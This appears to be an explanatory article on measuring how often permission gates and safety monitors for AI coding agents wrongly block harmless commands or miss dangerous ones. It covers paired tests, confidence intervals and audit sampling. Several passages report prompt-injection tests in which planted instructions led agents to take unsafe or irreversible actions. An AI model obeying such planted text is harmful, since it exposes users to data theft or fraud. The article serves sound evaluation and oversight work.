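| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Using observed effects cut the number of blocked twins from 63 to 1, and CAPER stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Giving the approver the full dialogue instead of the bare command prevented harm but also increased false denials. The command-only approver seems to have judged commands largely by their appearance. It blocked every twin that ran a bare script or a compiled program, but only 3 of the 52 that used "make".

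For the row with predicted effects, a model read the command and the files it referred to, then predicted what would happen. With these predictions, the approver prevented slightly more harm than it did with observed effects, but it blocked as many twins as before. It blocked every compiled twin, whose code the predictor couldn't read, and 46% of the script twins, even though the predictor could read their code. Wu and colleagues think the approver blocks these twins because predictions leave it uncertain.

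An approver still needs good judgement when it can see an action's observed effects, though. Showing these effects to a weaker model cut the share of harmless twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The results for existing gates show why a tester needs both halves of the pair.

| Gate | Harmful commands blocked | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% |
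| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Judged on the twins alone, Qwen3Guard is perfect and auto mode is very good. Judged on the dangerous tasks alone, both look too lenient, and the obvious remedy is a stricter setting. The pairs show that this remedy would fail, because the first five gates block dangerous commands and harmless ones at almost the same rate. They lack information, not strictness. (Auto mode ran here with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of Anthropic's own model, so its row does not give the error rates of the product as sold.)

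The twin column counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool, so it understates how often some gates block commands in twins. TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 177 of the 204 tasks. Only 102 tasks were dangerous, so it must have blocked a command in at least 75 twins, although its official figure is 9. By the same arithmetic, CAPER blocked a command in at least five twins, although its official figure is one.

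### Tasks without twins, and other limits

Wu and colleagues also ran the gates on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out naively. Without a gate, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The five gates that judge only text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and CAPER reduced it to 6.7%.

CAPER's wrong denials are harder to measure with SABER. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%, while the share in which it declined or stopped to ask before doing harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Wu and colleagues count both as "safe outcomes". Their total barely changed, but a user who wanted the work done would notice the difference. SABER has no twins, so we can't tell how many of the lost completions wrong denials caused.

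The benchmark's grader also raised false alarms. For example, it treated a search for the text "scp" as if the agent had run scp, a file-transfer program. Correcting such mistakes lowered CAPER's harm rate from 9.0% to 6.7% and auto mode's from 16.0% to 14.8%. CAPER had the lowest rate both before and after the corrections.

The researchers ran each task once. CAPER judges only shell commands, and it can undo changes inside the container but not effects outside it, so it needs the network off. A command may also behave differently the next time it runs. Most importantly, neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how CAPER works and adapts to it, so the 84.3% applies to hidden harm that doesn't change in response to the gate. The 102 pairs also come from only 13 projects, which limits their variety.

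### Pairs that differ in permission

Sometimes a reviewer blocks a harmless action because it doesn't know who may do what. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a prohibited use of some data with an authorised use that the task requires. The system passes a pair only if it blocks the prohibited use and completes the authorised one. A reviewer that judged by the type of content usually withheld the forbidden data but passed no pairs, because it withheld the permitted data too. Identifying the exact record and enforcing its permission in software raised the score to about 99%.

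In another of their experiments, several agents each held a fragment of a protected record. The reviewer let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions when it checked the fragments one at a time, and none when it checked them together. The system delivered 459 of 480 authorised items in both conditions. The policy and the proposed actions were also the same, and only what the reviewer could read differed.

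A joint score of this kind is a good headline number because a gate that always blocks and a gate that always allows both score zero. It doesn't show which half of the pair went wrong, so a tester should also report the two error rates. Neither the joint score nor the error rates predict how often users will meet a false denial, which has to be measured on real traffic. YoloFS-Ext consists entirely of requests to run a tool with unknown contents, and the 61.8% would be far lower over a normal day's commands.

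### False alarms in a review queue

When a monitor flags records for people to read, reviewers decide whether each flagged record shows a real danger, then divide the number of false alarms by the number of alarms they reviewed. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were false across four combinations of dataset and monitor, for a total of 239 false alarms out of 510.

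The monitors' own scores barely distinguished false alarms from real ones. Of the 104 alarms in the fifth of each queue that the monitor rated least risky, 50 were false. A random selection of the same size would have included about 49. Raising the alarm threshold would have discarded real dangers almost as fast as false alarms. A ranking model trained on unlabelled alarms and 40 known-safe records per setting did better. Of the 104 alarms it ranked most likely to be false, 65 were false. Reviewers could use such a ranking to clear likely false alarms first, but more than a third of those 104 were real.

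These percentages are shares of alarms, not false-deny rates, because the queue leaves out harmless records that never raised an alarm. The false-deny rate would be 24% if the 239 false alarms came from 1,000 harmless records, but 0.24% if they came from 100,000.

On a dataset called TraceSafe, 122 of 269 alarms (45%) from the monitor AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B were false, compared with 213 of 2,427 (9%) on Agent-SafetyBench. The monitor may have been more accurate on Agent-SafetyBench, or that dataset may have contained a larger share of dangerous records. A team can't tell which from the alarms alone. To calculate the false-deny rate, the team must also log how many records the monitor checked and estimate how many of those were harmless.

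### What a wrong denial costs

The least disruptive outcome of a denial is a retry. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason for a denial, and in OpenAI's snapshot the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials. To measure the disruption, the log should link each denial to the agent's next actions, the extra time they took, whether the task was finished, and whether the new action had the same effect as the blocked one. If the effect was the same, the user lost only a little time when the blocked action was harmless, but allowing the retry was a miss when the action was dangerous.

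In the other three cases, the agent stopped to ask the user. A user who is watching may answer within seconds, but if the user has gone home, a night's work may be lost. The log should show how long the agent waited, what the user decided and whether anyone completed the task later. An abandoned session can look like a finished one in the log, so it helps to compare completion rates on similar tasks with and without the gate, or to ask users.

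The worst outcome is that the user removes the gate. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent approval requests drove users to switch to Full Access mode, which enforces no limits, or to grant very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". OpenAI accepted that its code-review agent would catch somewhat fewer real problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. When a gate reviews too many mundane actions, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends first adjusting the sandbox boundary, for instance by making a scratch folder writable, and warns against broad exceptions.

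To detect this, a team should log every change of permission mode and every new exception, with the time since the last denial. Trębacz and colleagues also track user overrides, added delay and the commands that most often need review. Users who switch the gate off no longer appear in its data, and they are probably the ones it blocked most. The measured false-deny rate can therefore fall even if the gate hasn't changed, so a team should always report it with the share of sessions that still have the gate on.

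## How much a small test can show

Testers can collect thousands of harmless actions, but dangerous ones are scarce, so many published miss rates are based on only a few dozen or a few hundred cases. With so few cases, the measured rate can differ widely by chance from the gate's true miss rate, which is the rate it would have over an unlimited number of similar cases.

### Putting an interval around a miss rate

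Suppose a gate has a true miss rate of p, and a tester runs it on n independent dangerous cases. The measured rate varies from sample to sample, with a typical error (the standard error) of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true rate of 17% and 52 cases, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method, the normal approximation, takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well with thousands of cases but fails in small tests, especially when the measured rate is near zero, as it should be for a good gate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval has zero width when a test finds no misses, which wrongly implies that the gate is certain to be perfect.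 In their simulations with 100 cases, the 95% intervals captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that for accurate classifiers tested on fewer than 50 cases, the intervals often captured the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

Two other methods hold up much better. For x misses in n cases, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

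(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

The interval's midpoint is the miss rate the tester would get after adding about two misses and two catches to the data. This keeps the interval from shrinking to a single point at zero when the test finds no misses.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For nine misses, its upper end is the true rate at which nine or fewer misses would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which nine or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is, but it is usually somewhat wider than necessary.

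| Misses in 52 cases | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.0% to 27.6% | 9.4% to 29.7% | 8.2% to 30.3% |
| 2 | −1.4% to 9.1% | 1.1% to 13.0% | 0.5% to 13.2% |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.9% | 0% to 6.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals because Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider, while Anglin finds either reasonable. Another popular method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the test's own cases. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against it for tests with fewer than 100 cases because the intervals it produces are usually too narrow.

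The row with nine misses corresponds to Anthropic's 17% for auto mode. Its intervals are only illustrative, because Anthropic seems to have averaged several runs over the same 52 cases (6.6%, the figure for stage 1, is not a whole number of cases). Averaging evens out the classifier's inconsistency but adds no new cases.

Even a wide interval is enough to answer some questions. Ji and colleagues found a 70% miss rate for the classifier, with a Wilson interval of 60% to 79%, so chance alone does not explain the gap between their result and Anthropic's.

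A tester can also choose the precision first and then calculate how many cases are needed. By Anglin's figures, measuring a miss rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 145 dangerous cases, and measuring it to within 2.5 points takes about 560. Harmless cases in the test set do not count towards these totals.

### When a test finds no misses

If a gate misses a share p of dangerous actions, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

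(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n cases with no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. For 52 cases, it is 5.8%. (The table gives 6.8% to 6.9% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper end.)

Solving the exact equation for n gives the number of test cases needed. Kaur (2026) reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test needs 299 cases without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1%. If there is one miss, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 cases.

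A gate needs a miss rate well below 1% to have a good chance of passing the 299-case test, which allows no misses. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a gate could miss only about one dangerous action in 2,800. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a gate's miss rate is above 1%.

A test with no failures also does little to show which of two rates far below the bound is correct. Kaur calculates that a system would get through 520 trials without a failure 59% of the time if its true failure rate were 0.1%, and 77% of the time if the rate were 0.05%.

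### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, tested coding agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as stealing sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. The scenarios may not represent real attacks.

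Anthropic reports these results:

| Agent | With its gate | Without its gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% for each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, so the zeros are weak evidence about how often it misses dangerous actions.

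The same test provides more evidence about Codex's Auto-review, because the attacks often succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts without the reviewer and 42 with it, a drop of about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the 5.83% success rate may be out of date. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs that lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

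In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the tickets, logs and messages of a simulated computer network and gave these to agents built on three small open models. Without a gate to check each proposed action against trusted records, the agents took unsafe actions in 198 of 240 cases. With the gate, they took none. This is good evidence that the gate worked as designed, but a zero was close to guaranteed because the attacks could not alter the records.

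### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten cases

The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.4% for 0 successes in 720 attempts, but only if the attempts are independent. Ten runs of one scenario share the same task and the same planted text, so if an attack fails once, it will probably fail again. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent cases, and the bound would be about 4%.

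The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike repeated runs are. It is 0 when runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 when every run of a scenario has the same outcome. With m runs per scenario, the variance of the measured rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. For m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 720 runs give about as much information as 131 independent ones.

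| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| r = 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| r = 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

A test with no successes can't be used to estimate r, because every run had the same outcome. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured values from about 0.30 to 0.77 for agents repeatedly attempting the same questions. These values are for correct answers, not resistance to attacks, but they make 0.5 a reasonable guess. Values of r in that range would put the bound between 1.5% and 3.3%.

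Kaur warns that using the effective sample size this way is only a rough shortcut, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own success rate. With r = 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 1.4% instead of 2.3%. The bound from the 72 scenarios alone, about 4%, does not depend on r or on the model, so it is the safest to quote. Even that bound assumes the scenarios are independent, which would be false if many of them came from a few templates.

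Researchers often count runs of the same scenario with different models as independent cases. *NetInjectBench* reports an upper bound of 1.58% for 240 cases, which were 80 scenarios each run with three models. Counting only the scenarios raises the bound to about 3.7% by the rule of three. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) calls this error the "pseudo-replication trap" and gives the example of running four models on three tasks and reporting a sample of 12.

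A related mistake is to count failures in one unit and trials in another. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts led to harmful responses. The share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated from those numbers.

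For a fixed number of runs, adding scenarios is better than repeating them. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that with 400 runs and a typical mix of easy and hard tasks, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. But writing a new scenario takes more work than rerunning an old one, and a few repeats still help show how consistent the system is.

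### Comparing two monitors on the same cases

When two monitors judge the same cases, comparing their separate intervals ignores which cases each one missed. In an invented example, monitor A misses 20 of 100 dangerous cases and monitor B misses 12. Their Wilson intervals overlap (13% to 29% and 7% to 20%), but the test may still be able to separate the monitors, depending on how often they miss the same cases.

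| | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | McNemar p-value | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar mistakes | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 to 15 points |
| Different mistakes | 2 | 18 | 10 | 0.14 | −3 to 18 points |

McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the monitors disagree. If the monitors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, so the test calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did. A 10–2 split would be unusual, but an 18–10 split would not. The p-values here come from the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. The intervals use the Bonett-Price method, which adds one to the count of each kind of disagreement. Arawjo recommends both methods for small tests.

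To compare two monitors on the same cases, a tester should record a set of actions once and submit it to both. If each monitor instead supervises its own live agent, its denials change what the agent does next, so the two monitors judge different actions. The tester should also submit each action several times, since a monitor can give different verdicts on the same action, as the gate that Yang and colleagues retested did.

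Paired tests such as McNemar's also assume that cases are independent. Shayoni and colleagues compared their gate with a second language model that reviewed each proposal. The reviewer let through 24 unsafe actions that the gate stopped, and the gate let through none that the reviewer stopped. This difference is highly significant under McNemar's test, but 23 of the 24 actions came from the agent built on one model, Qwen2.5-7B. With the other two models, there was almost no difference between the gate and the reviewer.

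### Stopping early and reporting the best result

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the tester fixed the number of cases in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that such an interval may fail if the tester watches the results and stops when they look good. In a large test with ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes the true rate is about 19%, not 5%. A tester who wants to stop early can use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed to have a 95% chance of all containing the true rate. These intervals remain valid whenever the tester stops.

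Retesting after a failure causes a similar problem. Suppose a gate has a true miss rate of 1%, and its developers test it on 299 new cases after each of several changes that don't improve it. Each test has a 5% chance of showing no misses, so over ten tests the chance of at least one such result is 40%. Anyone who sees only that result will wrongly conclude that the miss rate is below 1%. Developers should report every test they ran.

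Choosing the best of several settings also makes results look better than they are, because the best score is probably due partly to chance. If five settings all had a true miss rate of 17%, and a tester tried each on a different set of 52 cases, the lowest measured rate would average about 11%. Using the same 52 cases for all five would usually reduce this bias but not remove it.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on 14 public benchmarks and found that top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so it is largest on small tests. It can also build up when developers make many rounds of changes and keep whichever version scores best. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), after 19 rounds of automated changes, the apparent improvement was too large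 by an average of 10.8 points when 16 cases guided the choices, 6.1 points with 64 and 1.8 points with 256.

The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on one set of cases and measure its error rates on a held-out set. When dangerous cases are scarce, this leaves few for the measurement. Splitting 52 cases in half leaves 26, and even if the gate catches all 26, its true miss rate could be as high as 11%.

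## Finding missed dangers in live traffic

Live traffic contains the real dangerous actions that small test sets lack, but the ones a gate misses are among the actions it allowed, which people rarely look at. A person interrupted by a block often finds out whether it was right, but nobody learns that the gate should have stopped an allowed action unless that action does visible damage.

A high detection rate can leave out misses entirely. In 2021, Facebook's systems found more than 97% of removed hate speech before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. But as Meta concedes in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), this rate doesn't show what the company is missing. It counts only removed posts, so a post that neither the software nor a user caught doesn't affect it.

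### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. People who test positive usually get a definitive examination, while people who test negative usually don't. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which doctors screen 500 patients with a scan and then biopsy some of them.

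| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased, of those biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan missed 5 of the 55 who had the disease, a miss rate of 9%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales the biopsy results up to all the patients in each group. Of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans, 50 had the disease, which implies about 67 of all 100. Of the 40 with normal scans, 5 had it, which implies about 50 of all 400. The corrected miss rate is 50 / (67 + 50), or 43%.

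For a gate, the same correction is:

miss rate = (A × a) / (A × a + B × b)

where A and B are the numbers of allowed and blocked actions, and a and b are the shares of checked actions in each group that turned out to be dangerous.

The correction assumes that the checked actions are typical of their group. That holds if someone picks them at random. If people check an allowed action only after something has gone wrong, *a* and the corrected miss rate are both too high.

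The corrected miss rate is also very unstable when the checks find few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two diseased patients instead of five, it would have been 23%. It would have been 13% with one and zero with none. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity (the share of diseased patients caught) of 100% because its checks had found no misses. One miss would have cut that to 70%. The problem is worse for auditors of a permission gate, since dangerous actions are usually much rarer than disease in a screening clinic.

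### Random audits find almost nothing

Suppose a gate allows a million actions in a week, 100 of them dangerous, and blocks another 300 dangerous ones. Its miss rate is 25%. To estimate that rate, a team audits a random sample of 2,000 allowed actions.

On average, the audit finds 0.2 misses. It has an 82% chance of finding none, which gives an estimate of zero. If it finds one, the estimate is 500, because each audited action represents 500 allowed actions. No possible estimate is close to the true figure of 100. By the rule of three, if the audit finds none, there were probably fewer than 1,500 misses, so the miss rate could still be as high as 83%. Estimating the number of misses to within 20% would require auditing about 490,000 actions, nearly half of those allowed.

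Random audits work well when misses are common. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. Of the comments it let through, 4.1% were toxic, so a random audit of 2,000 of them would find about 82 toxic comments.

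### Auditing by risk score

When misses are rare, an auditor can look harder where they are more likely. A monitor scores every allowed action for risk, and the auditor divides the actions into groups by score, known as strata, and checks a larger share of the riskier ones. The estimate then scales each group's result back up:

estimated misses = sum over groups of N × (x / n)

where N is the number of allowed actions in the group, n the number audited and x the number of misses found.

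Importance sampling takes this further and gives each action its own chance of selection. If the auditor makes n draws and an action has probability q of coming up on each, a miss found there counts as 1 / (n × q) misses. An action that is twice as likely to come up counts half as much. (Researchers use the same technique to draw rare outputs from a model, but here it applies to actions that have already happened.)

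A poor monitor therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every allowed action, including those the monitor never scored, has some chance of being selected. For example, the project edits that auto mode exempts from its classifier would need their own group.

Pinterest has used this method every day for more than a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the sampling, which weights each post by its views multiplied by a risk score. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with weighting by views alone. When the risk scores were made much worse at telling violations from acceptable posts in a simulation, the confidence interval became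 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

Favoring high-scoring posts too strongly makes the estimate less precise, however. In simulation, sampling posts in proportion to their score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as that, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were violations. A few posts with tiny chances of selection carried such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

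Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. They divide the cases into groups, then favour high-scoring cases within each group. Their estimator is:

error rate = sum over groups of w × (average of z × p / q)

Here w is the group's share of all cases, and z is 1 if the sampled case is an error and 0 otherwise. The chance of drawing that case from its group is p under uniform sampling and q under the weighted sampling actually used.

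They prove when the combination beats each method alone, assuming that each group receives labels in proportion to its size. The combination removes the chance variation in how many cases come from each group, but it may take fewer cases than plain importance sampling does from the groups where weighted sampling is noisiest. It beats plain importance sampling if the first effect outweighs the second. It beats plain stratified sampling if weighting by score reduces the variance on average across the groups, even if it increases the variance in some of them.

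The experiments measured efficiency relative to random sampling. An efficiency of 6 means random sampling would need about six times as many labels to reach the same expected squared error.

| Dataset and number of labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data, 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary data, 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
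| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

On the breast cancer data, the scores were a poor guide, and importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling until the researchers added the groups. On another set of digits, with 80 labels, the combination did worse than importance sampling alone, scoring 2.2 against 3.4. The rarest errors in these experiments made up 0.44% of cases, 44 times the rate of misses in the gate example. The researchers also assumed that every label was correct.

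### The low-score group

Now suppose the monitor ranks 80 of the gate's 100 misses among the riskiest 10,000 actions. The auditor splits the 2,000 audits evenly between that group and the other 990,000 actions.

| Group | Actions | True misses | Audited | Likely finds | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 10,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 8 | 80 | about 140 |
| The rest | 990,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | about 3,000 |

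In the first group, the audit finds about eight misses, each representing ten, for an estimate of 80. In the second group, the audit has a 98% chance of finding no misses. If it finds none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000 of 990,000, or nearly 3,000 misses. With 300 correct blocks, the estimated miss rate is 80/380, or 21%, close to the true 25%. But the audit can't rule out a rate of about 90%, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from actions the monitor rated as safe.

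The textbook standard error is zero for a group in which the auditor finds no misses, so the auditor should report a separate bound for each group. A miss in the second sample is unlikely, but one would count as 990 and raise the estimate from 80 to 1,070.

Splitting the audits differently helps only a little. The standard error is about 220 misses for a random audit of 2,000 actions and about 140 for the even split. The best split puts five-sixths of the audits in the low-score group and lowers the standard error to about 120, which is still more than the 100 actual misses. A team that wanted to catch as many misses as possible would instead audit only the riskiest group. That goal is closer to the aim of *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), which caps the share of AI errors that escape review while reviewing as few decisions as possible.

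A better monitor wouldn't lower the bound of 3,000 either, because the bound depends only on the size of the group and the number of audits. Lowering it to 100 takes about 30,000 audits that find no missed dangers. A team could do 1,000 a week for 30 weeks, if the miss rate stays roughly constant. The team could also shrink the group by using software to exclude actions that could not have done harm, perhaps because they only listed files. If this excludes 900,000 actions, 1,000 clean audits of the remaining 90,000 give a bound of about 270, though that bound doesn't cover any harmful actions the software wrongly excluded.

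### When the labeller is wrong

Few teams can afford to have people audit 30,000 actions, but a model can label them instead. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut the cost of their measurements by more than 90%. However, when dangerous actions are rare, most of the model's flags may be false alarms, just as most of a gate's blocks are.

The Rogan-Gladen correction adjusts for this. It uses the labeller's sensitivity, the share of dangerous actions it recognises, and its specificity, the share of harmless actions it clears. The labeller flags some actions correctly and some by mistake, so:

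observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity flags 1% of actions as dangerous, the true rate is 0.005 / 0.895, or about 0.56%, and roughly half of the flagged actions are harmless.

The result depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. A sensitivity of 80% would change the corrected rate only slightly, to 0.63%, while a specificity of 99.0% would reduce it to zero. To measure specificity, the team needs many harmless actions that people have already labelled. If the model wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 such actions, its actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%, which would put the corrected rate between about 0.9% and zero.

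In the low-score group, the same labeller would flag about five of the 1,000 sampled actions, probably all of them harmless. The weighting would turn those five into nearly 5,000 misses that never happened, which would ruin the audit. People therefore need to check every action that the model flags in this group. Similarly, when their estimate suddenly rises, Dobi and colleagues send the violations that affect it most to experts before accepting the change as real.

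Once people are checking the flags, the labeller can search the whole group instead of a sample. It would flag about 5,000 of the 990,000 actions, and if its sensitivity is 90%, people who checked those flags would find 18 of the 20 misses. They would find far more misses per check than in 1,000 random audits. However, the labeller may catch a much smaller share of these misses than of the known dangerous cases used to measure its sensitivity, because both the gate and the monitor missed them. People could only find this out by randomly auditing the actions the labeller cleared.

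Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on a simulated judge (a model that grades other models' output) with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The correction still works if the share of dangerous actions in the audited traffic differs from that in the calibration cases, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on both.

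When an event is rare, a team that already has some human labels often gains nothing by adding a judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is right 99% of the time, both when the event occurred and when it didn't, gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only if the true rate is above about 1%. This holds even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

A judge's error rates often change from one setting to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for random guessing, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any calibration mistake. In one comparison that used a single calibration for both models, the correction put the wrong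 model ahead with high confidence. A team that compares two versions of a gate or an agent should therefore calibrate the labeller separately on each.

An audit should also calibrate its judge on the traffic being audited. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which the judge's errors depended on what the agent had done. Estimates that relied on 4,800 labels from elsewhere were off by 7.7 percentage points on average. Estimates that combined the judge's verdicts with human labels for a random 12% of the target episodes were off by about 2 points on average.

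Human reviewers make mistakes too. In one policy area at Pinterest, the majority vote of three reviewers had a false-alarm rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so a single reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the acceptable posts in that test set. Ordinary traffic may be easier to judge, but at that rate one reviewer checking 1,000 harmless actions would wrongly report 19 of them as missed dangers.

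### Estimates from two lists

Some misses are found without an audit. Employees report some harmful actions that the gate allowed, and a monitor that reads finished sessions flags some too, which reviewers then confirm. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many misses are in neither set of cases, based on the overlap between the two.

If the lists are independent, the monitor should catch the same share of the reported misses as it does of all misses. The total is then roughly the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number of misses on both. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which applied the method to two disease registers, uses a version by Chapman that works better for small numbers:

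total = (L1 + 1) × (L2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

where L1 and L2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of cases on both.

In the gate example, suppose that 50 of the 100 misses are obvious, such as a deleted database, and 50 are subtle, such as a small change to an access setting. Employees report 60% of the obvious misses and the monitor catches 80% of them, independently of each other. Neither catches any of the subtle ones. Employees therefore report 30 misses, the monitor catches 40, and 24 are on both lists. Chapman's formula gives a total of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44 to 55. The estimate is precise but only half the true number, because the method counts only the misses that at least one source could catch.

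The same happens, to a lesser degree, whenever a miss on one list is more likely to be on the other. If a monitor's flag prompts an employee to file a report, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. If employees leave flagged sessions to the security team and report only the others, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Researchers can't tell which of these is happening from two lists alone. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can test for dependence between them. A third source would not help with subtle misses that none of the three can catch.

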